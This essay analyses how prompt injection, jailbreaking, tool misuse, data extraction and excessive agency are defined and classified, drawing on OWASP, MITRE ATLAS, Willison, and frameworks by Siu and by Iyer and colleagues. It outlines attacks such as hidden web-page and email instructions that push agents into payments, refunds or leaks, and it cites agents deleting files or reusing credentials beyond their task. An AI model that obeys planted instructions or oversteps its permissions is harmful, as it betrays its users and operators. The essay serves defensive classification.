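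Models have clearly improved on fixed benchmarks. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on one of Gray Swan's injection tests. In figures that Schneier on Security quoted in July, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.6% of the time against Mythos 5 and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. They succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another developer.

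Comparisons between different tests are much less reliable, because the model, safeguards, environment and attacker may all differ at once. To separate their effects, a researcher has to change one factor at a time, as Salbego (2026) does in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, a study of 14 models.

### Why few recorded incidents name injection

Despite these success rates, injection does not dominate the record of real incidents. OWASP examined 7,714 incidents for its 2026 list and could classify 6,639 of them. Practitioners ranked injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten if OWASP had used incidents alone.

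Prompt injection could still account for several hundred incidents. It missed the top ten, so at least ten other categories had more incidents. If each incident belongs to one category, injection accounts for at most an eleventh of the classified total, or 603 incidents. It might also have been involved in some of the 1,075 incidents that OWASP couldn't classify.

OWASP argues that firms work hard to stop injection, so few successful attacks reach public databases and the count understates the risk. This is partly convincing, since defences do stop many standard attacks and firms have little reason to publicise an email they blocked. But persistent attackers can beat many of the same defences, so the explanation works only if few real attackers have been persistent. It is also hard to test, because under OWASP's reasoning either a high or a low count would support putting injection at the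 top of the list.

Attackers may also have made little use of injection so far. Stolen passwords and ordinary scams still work, and few agents could spend money until recently. This may be changing. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Both reports show that criminals are interested, but hidden text and new tools are not evidence of a successful theft.

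The way people record incidents probably matters as well. If the shop discovered its customer list for sale, it might never find the email that caused the leak. The second Gray Swan competition showed that an agent can do harm and still give its user a normal-looking reply. The shop would report only the leak, and a database with one label per incident would list it under disclosure. According to OWASP, practitioners' concern about disclosure closely matches its share of incidents. Some of those incidents may have begun with an injection, although accidental leaks could explain the match equally well.

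Recording incidents by outcome probably explains at least part of the low count, because injection is a route to harm, while most other categories describe the harm itself or a weakness in the system. Researchers could test this if databases recorded how each incident began as well as how it ended. To test OWASP's explanation properly, they would also need firms to publish how many injections they block.

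### Abuse without injection

Better records would still include many incidents with no injection. The employee who rewords a request until the assistant writes a fake bank message is jailbreaking it without any outside text. Memorised data can leak through ordinary queries, and accidents like the PocketOS deletion need no attacker. Screening incoming emails would catch none of these, and training the model to ignore instructions in web pages wouldn't prevent them.

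## Where one category ends and the next begins

Some specialists would call the employee's fake bank message a prompt injection too, because they treat jailbreaking as a form of injection. Others insist the two are different attacks and say confusing them leads firms to choose the wrong defences.

### Whether jailbreaking is a form of injection

Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his definitions. Prompt injection attacks an application by joining untrusted text to a trusted prompt that the developer wrote. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model. Willison says an attack isn't prompt injection unless it joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt. He named it after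 SQL injection, which depends on the same kind of joining.

In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) says he used to think of prompt injection as tricking a model into doing something bad and jailbreaking as tricking it into breaking a company's terms of service, which made every jailbreak an injection. He changed his mind after a conversation on X, and now connects injection with the failure of current models to tell the developer's original instructions apart from other text.

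OWASP has instead grouped jailbreaking with prompt injection. In an early version of *LLM01*, its entry on prompt injection, OWASP wrote that direct injections were "also known as 'jailbreaking'" and described them as a user overwriting or revealing the system prompt. This gives jailbreaking a third meaning, since a system prompt can contain rules that have nothing to do with safety. According to Pillar Security, a firm that sells AI security products, the 2025 edition classed jailbreaking as a form of injection. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* describes the current edition as keeping OWASP's broad definition of injection, which depends on what the developer intended. That definition covers most jailbreaks, because a developer who trains a model to refuse something doesn't intend it to comply.

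Willison (2024) criticised NIST's 106-page report on attacks against machine learning for including jailbreaking in a section on direct prompt injection.

MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has separate entries for prompt injection and jailbreaking. *LLM Prompt Injection* covers crafted prompts that make a model act in unintended ways and can give an attacker a foothold for further steps. *LLM Jailbreak* covers getting a model to override its safety behaviour, through prompts or by changing its weights. Pillar Security reports that ATLAS also treats jailbreaking as a form of injection, but the separate entries don't support this, since changing a model's weights doesn't involve injecting text.

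Jailbreaking and prompt injection can be grouped together because both manipulate a model through crafted input, and a shorter list is easier to use. Pillar Security accepts this but warns that a single category can hide differences that matter when a firm evaluates tools. A product sold as "prompt injection protection" might stop jailbreaks, hostile emails, or only some of either. For example, a filter that detects requests for scam messages would probably miss a polite line in an email asking the kitchenware shop's assistant to forward the customer list.

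Willison's test is harder to apply than it sounds because most commercial chatbots have a system prompt, so almost anything a user types joins untrusted text to trusted text. The employee's request for a fake bank message does too, but that alone doesn't determine its category. It counts as a jailbreak because it gets past the model's safety training. The two definitions therefore overlap, and an email that makes the assistant show an employee a scam message meets both.

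OWASP's definition, by contrast, is too broad. It includes a customer accidentally confusing the assistant, because that also changes its behaviour in a way the developer didn't intend. Calling this an injection does little to help the shop decide what to fix. Willison's distinction is more useful for choosing defences, as long as both labels can apply to the same attack.

### Four tests of an agent's action

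The wording of an instruction is often not enough to tell whether it is an attack. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to delete a particular file, which might be routine cleanup that the user asked for or sabotage that an outsider planted. A filter that checks only the wording has to block both or allow both.

They propose to judge each action against its context. The context contains the user's request, the agent's earlier steps, its memory, the state of the outside systems, a list of authenticated sources and a map of permissions. The map consists of pairs. For example, it might contain the pair (Alice, Alice's calendar) but not (Alice, Bob's calendar), so an agent working for Alice may open only her own. An action is secure if it has four properties:

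- **Task alignment:** the user's objective is one the agent may pursue, and the agent's steps so far serve it.
- **Action alignment:** the next action also serves that objective.
- **Source authorisation:** the instructions that caused the action came from authenticated sources, such as a logged-in user.
- **Data isolation:** the permission map allows each piece of information to go where the action sends it.

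Siu and colleagues illustrate these with a cooking assistant. Suppose the user asks it to find a recipe and order the ingredients. If it starts shopping for a frying pan the recipe recommends, it has left the task. If the user only wants suggestions and the assistant turns on the microphone to listen for clues about ingredients, it is still working on the task, but the request doesn't allow that action. If it mentions one user's grocery budget to another user, it breaks data isolation.

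A task and an action are rather hard to tell apart, since putting the pan in the basket is also an action that doesn't serve the request. Timing separates them more clearly, because the check on the task covers only steps the agent has already taken and so can't prevent the first wrong one. If that step is a payment or a deletion, the check on the action has to catch it.

To run these checks, software would need to determine which text caused an action, where that text came from and whether the action serves the user's objective. Siu and colleagues use "oracles" for this, functions that they assume give the right answer, but no such functions exist. Tracing an action to the text that caused it is an open research problem. Another language model can judge whether an action serves the user's objective, but an attacker may fool that model too. The framework is therefore a specification for defences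 to approximate rather than a product a shop can install.

### The four kinds of abuse as failed tests

A jailbreak fails the task alignment test because its objective is forbidden. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a logged-in researcher asks a biology assistant for help with a bioweapon. The assistant should refuse this request no matter who makes it.

Siu and colleagues call it a direct prompt injection when a customer tells a service agent to ignore its instructions and explain the company's pricing algorithm. An internal auditor could properly ask the same question, so the objective isn't forbidden in itself. It conflicts only with what the developer wants for customers.

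In a jailbreak, the user gets past a limit that applies in every setting, while in a direct injection the user gets past a limit that a developer has set for a particular application. This distinction separates the two better than the joining of text does. A model may be very good at refusing weapons questions and still reveal a pricing algorithm that the developer told it to keep confidential. The two categories can still overlap, because a developer may repeat a safety rule in the system prompt, and one request can then break both limits.

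Tool misuse fails the test of action alignment. The agent has permission to use the tool and is still working on the user's task, but the particular use doesn't serve that task. Siu and colleagues call this capability misuse. Their example is a recipe agent that looks through the user's medical records for dietary restrictions. Many people would object to that, but someone with a nut allergy might be grateful, so whether the search counts as misuse depends heavily on who is judging. Asking whether the user would have approved the search gives a clearer answer than asking whether it could help with the recipe.

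Sensitive data extraction fails the test of data isolation because information reaches someone who isn't allowed to have it. The test also covers accidental and delayed leaks. In one example, a coding agent sees an administrator's password while fixing a database on Monday and uses it for an unrelated job on Friday. Most benchmarks would not detect this because they clear the agent's memory between tasks.

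Siu and colleagues have no category for excessive agency. It fits their scheme best as a pair in the permission map that no approved task needs, such as one that lets the shop's assistant delete customer records. This weakness can exist even when every action so far has passed all four tests.

A careless permission map can also weaken the tests themselves, because the check on data isolation relies on it. If the shop had recorded that the assistant may send any customer's details to any address, the check would approve an email containing the whole customer list. The only remaining safeguard would be the judgement that the email doesn't serve the task.

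### A condition that changes nothing

Siu and colleagues combine the four properties into a single formula. Write T for task alignment, A for action alignment, S for an authenticated source and D for data isolation. An action is secure when

T and A and (S or A) and D

The third condition is looser than the property it represents because it allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the resulting action serves the task. This is reasonable because a user who asks a cooking assistant to follow a recipe from a website wants it to follow the website's instruction about oven temperature.

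But the formula already requires A by itself, which makes the third condition redundant. The table shows every combination of A and S.

| Action serves the task (A) | Source authenticated (S) | S or A | A and (S or A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | No |

The last column is identical to the first, so the source doesn't affect the result. The formula reduces to T and A and D.

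This contradicts an example that Siu and colleagues use to show why the source matters. A user asks a cooking assistant to order the ingredients for dinner, and the recipe page contains a line telling the assistant which of the user's payment methods to use. They say the agent is still on its task and paying serves that task, but the action is insecure because only the user should choose the payment method. Under their formula, the same action passes unless the permission map forbids it.

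If the map allows both the oven temperature and the payment method, the four answers are the same for each. Both come from an unauthenticated page, and both serve the task. A formula that uses only these four answers therefore cannot allow one and block the other.

There are three obvious repairs. Removing "or A" would block the payment instruction, but the assistant could no longer follow a recipe. Judging A more strictly would also block it, if paying with a method the website chose no longer counted as serving the task. But S would still have no effect, and the judge would have to consider who made the choice, which is what S was for. The most promising repair is to specify which choices an outsider may make. For example, a recipe may set the temperature and the ingredients but not the payment method. CaMeL's policies do something similar, and both approaches have the drawback that somebody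 has to write the policies for every tool.

The formula also misses some direct injections because its tests compare the agent's behaviour with the user's objective. Suppose a customer talks the shop's public chatbot into promising a 90% discount. Safety training doesn't forbid discounts, the promise serves the customer's request, the customer is logged in, and no private data moves. The action passes every test, although the shop never agreed to it. Siu and colleagues' separate definition of direct injection would catch this, because it compares the agent's steps with the developer's objective. Their combined formula omits that comparison, but adding it would be easy.

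The framework has other acknowledged limits. A series of actions can do harm even if each one serves its task. For instance, an agent might copy a sensitive file into a shared folder and later open the folder to everyone. The framework also excludes attacks that make a service unavailable or use up its resources, and it assumes one agent working for one user. Every attack documented in the 87 papers reviewed violated at least one of the framework's four properties, but the set isn't claimed to be complete.

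Siu and colleagues also offer some evidence that checking actions works better than marking sources. In the original AgentDojo tests, an injection detector cut successful attacks by 86% and a tool filter cut them by 88%, while marking outside text or repeating the user's request cut them by at most 28%. However, only the filter is a fair example of checking actions. The detector looks for suspicious text in what the agent reads, and Siu and colleagues elsewhere list such detectors under source authorisation. The detector also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 69.0% to 41.5%. The comparison therefore supports their view less strongly than it first appears to.

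A developer investigating an incident can still use the four questions without the formula, asking whether the agent should ever take the action, whether the action served the request, who gave the instruction and who received the data.

### Sorting attacks by target and technique

Iyer and colleagues instead classify attacks in a grid, with rows for what an attack achieves and columns for how it works, so nobody has to choose between the two. The rows come from STRIDE, an established list of six threats to software. The researchers left out two, spoofing and repudiation, because they judged that these don't apply to attacks made through a deployed model's inputs.

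Each column groups attacks by the defence they get around. Instructional attacks defeat the ranking of instructions, persuasion defeats safety training, and obfuscation defeats input filters. Cross-modal attacks use images or sound to avoid safety measures designed for text. Indirect injection crosses the boundary between trusted and untrusted content. The last column contains attacks on the model's internal workings. Each cell shows the number of attack types.

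| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 | 108 | 125 | 53 | 0 | 13 | 377 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 | 0 | 68 |
| Information theft | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 35 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 27 |
| Total | 110 | 122 | 132 | 61 | 49 | 33 | 507 |

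Jailbreaking roughly matches the top row of the grid, tool misuse the second and extraction the third. Indirect injection is a column, which makes sense because it describes a route. Excessive agency doesn't appear because the grid sorts attacks, and excessive agency is a weakness that an attack may exploit.

Iyer and colleagues call an attack a safety bypass (the first row) if it succeeds through what the model writes, and hijacking (the second row) if it needs the model to act. The fake bank message is therefore a safety bypass if the employee copies it out of a chat window, and hijacking if the assistant sends it.

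The rule is easy to apply, and it reflects that agents can do more harm than chatbots. But it puts the same trick in different rows depending on whether the model has a mail tool, although the column helps by labeling the trick as persuasion in both rows. "Hijacking" is also an odd word for an agent that does what its own user asks.

Of the 49 types of indirect injection, 45 are in the hijacking row. Iyer and colleagues explain that planted instructions work mainly when a model has tools. That is plausible, but the count reflects how they sorted the literature and doesn't measure how often attackers use these methods. One type may represent a single experiment or thousands of real attempts. Some types have never been tested in an experiment, because the researchers added 106 of the 507 types from security literature and their own reasoning about threats, after finding no mention of them in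 932 papers.

The table's zero for information theft by indirect injection is odd, because InjecAgent tests exactly this kind of theft. Iyer and colleagues even place both InjecAgent and AgentDojo in that square when they map benchmarks onto the grid. The figure is probably zero because stealing data through an agent requires a tool call, and the rule on actions puts such attacks in the hijacking row. An attack that emails a customer list to a stranger is both hijacking and theft, but a grid with one square for each type can show only one of them.

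People and models also disagree about where attacks belong. When a second language model reclassified 200 of the attacks, it chose the same row 94.5% of the time but the same square only 80.5% of the time. Most disagreements were about the technique. Two people who independently classified 115 attacks agreed on the square in 86.1% of cases. Agreeing on what an attack achieves seems easier than agreeing on how it works, which may be one reason the argument about injection has lasted longer than any argument about data theft.

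Safety bypasses fell from 92% of distinct attacks in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, while hijacking rose from 5% to 16%. Researchers are publishing more attacks on agents, so boundary cases that involve tools will probably become more common.

### What security testers can report

Companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, have to turn these distinctions into rules. HackerDNA, which trains security testers, says many programmes exclude model behaviour, or accept a prompt injection only if the tester shows an effect on a connected system. Under rules like these, a planted email that gets the assistant to pay a refund would qualify for a reward, but the employee's fake bank message would not, because it changes only what the model writes.

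This treats the connected system as the thing to protect. A company may reasonably exclude jailbreaks from a programme whose staff fix software, but jailbreaks can still cause harm. A universal jailbreak of a model's weapons safeguards, for instance, could endanger people without damaging any of the company's systems.

HackerDNA advises testers to look first at what the model can reach and to leave chat jailbreaks until last, because jailbreaks "make the best screenshots and the least valuable findings". That is good advice for testing the kitchenware shop, which bought its model from another company and can't retrain it. A company that develops models might reverse the order, because its models' refusals protect everyone its users could harm.

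The advice also treats excessive agency differently from the other categories. A tester who finds that a read-only feature logs in with an account that can change records can report this without attacking anything. The tester has to show that an injection's planted text influences the system. HackerDNA warns that trying this on someone else's assistant without permission is unauthorised access to whatever the assistant can reach, which can lead to prosecution in the US and the UK.

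### Six hard cases

The table classifies six incidents by outcome and lists the route or weakness in a separate column. The last column gives a fact that would change the classification of each incident.

| Case | Category | Route or weakness | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user obtains the system prompt | Sensitive data extraction | Direct injection, if the user overrides a rule against revealing it | The developer lets users see the prompt |
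| A jailbroken agent sends phishing mail | Jailbreaking and tool misuse | The user's own request | The agent uses the attacker's own mail account |
| An email triggers a refund | Tool misuse | Indirect injection, if the email overrides the employee's request | The complaint is true and the shop's policy allows the refund |
| An employee obtains salaries through an agent | Sensitive data extraction | Excessive agency, acting as a confused deputy | The employee has a right to see payroll |
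| An agent deletes files by mistake | Excessive agency | An ordinary error | The task needed that power and the agent had suitable checks |
| A trusted service's reply gives orders | Sensitive data extraction, if the agent sends private data | Indirect injection | The task needs the information requested |

Extracting a system prompt can be given two labels that appear to compete but are both correct. Siu and colleagues call it direct injection, which describes the route, while OWASP currently lists it under hidden context exposure, which describes the result. It usually isn't a jailbreak, because safety training has no general rule against repeating a developer's instructions. Its severity depends on whether the prompt contains something like a password.

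There are three ways to classify the phishing agent. Siu and colleagues would consider the objective forbidden but find no fault in the individual action, since sending the email serves the user's request. Iyer and colleagues would classify it as hijacking because the agent takes actions. It makes most sense to call it both a jailbreak, because the model should have refused, and tool misuse, because the shop never approved this use of its mail account. If a criminal ran the agent on their own account, it would be only a jailbreak, since no shop's approval would be needed.

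Three emails could lead a shop's AI assistant to issue the same refund. In the first, an honest customer reports a broken mixer. In the second, a fraudster uses the same words about a mixer that never existed. In the third, the sender hides an instruction to the assistant in a message about something else. The first refund follows the shop's policy. The fraudster causes tool misuse by lying, which doesn't override the developer's or the employee's instructions, so only the third email is clearly an injection.

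The framework is also inconsistent about the salary case. Siu and colleagues say that an agent that shows an employee everyone's pay violates source authorisation, because the employee has no right to the payroll database. But they define source authorisation as a test of whether the source is authenticated, and the employee is logged in. The leak does fit data isolation, because the permission map doesn't let payroll data go to that employee. An ordinary question can be enough to get the salaries, without a jailbreak or an injection.

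Accidental deletion is the hardest case to separate from tool misuse. If the user asks the agent to remove one file and it gets the name wrong, it is pursuing an approved purpose badly. The error is ordinary, and the weakness is the lack of a check. If the agent decides on its own to empty a folder to solve some other problem, nobody approved that purpose, and tool misuse applies as well. The PocketOS agent was closer to the second case, although nobody had meant to give it the token it used.

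A trusted service's reply may really come from the company it appears to come from, as the messages from Alibaba Cloud apparently did. Siu and colleagues require an unauthenticated source for an indirect injection, and they count some tools and system processes as authenticated. If the cloud provider's service counted as authenticated, its instructions wouldn't be an injection by their definition, although sending back the computer's login name would still fail the test of serving the user's task. OpenAI's ranking of roles is simpler here because it gives a tool's output no authority, whoever operates the tool.
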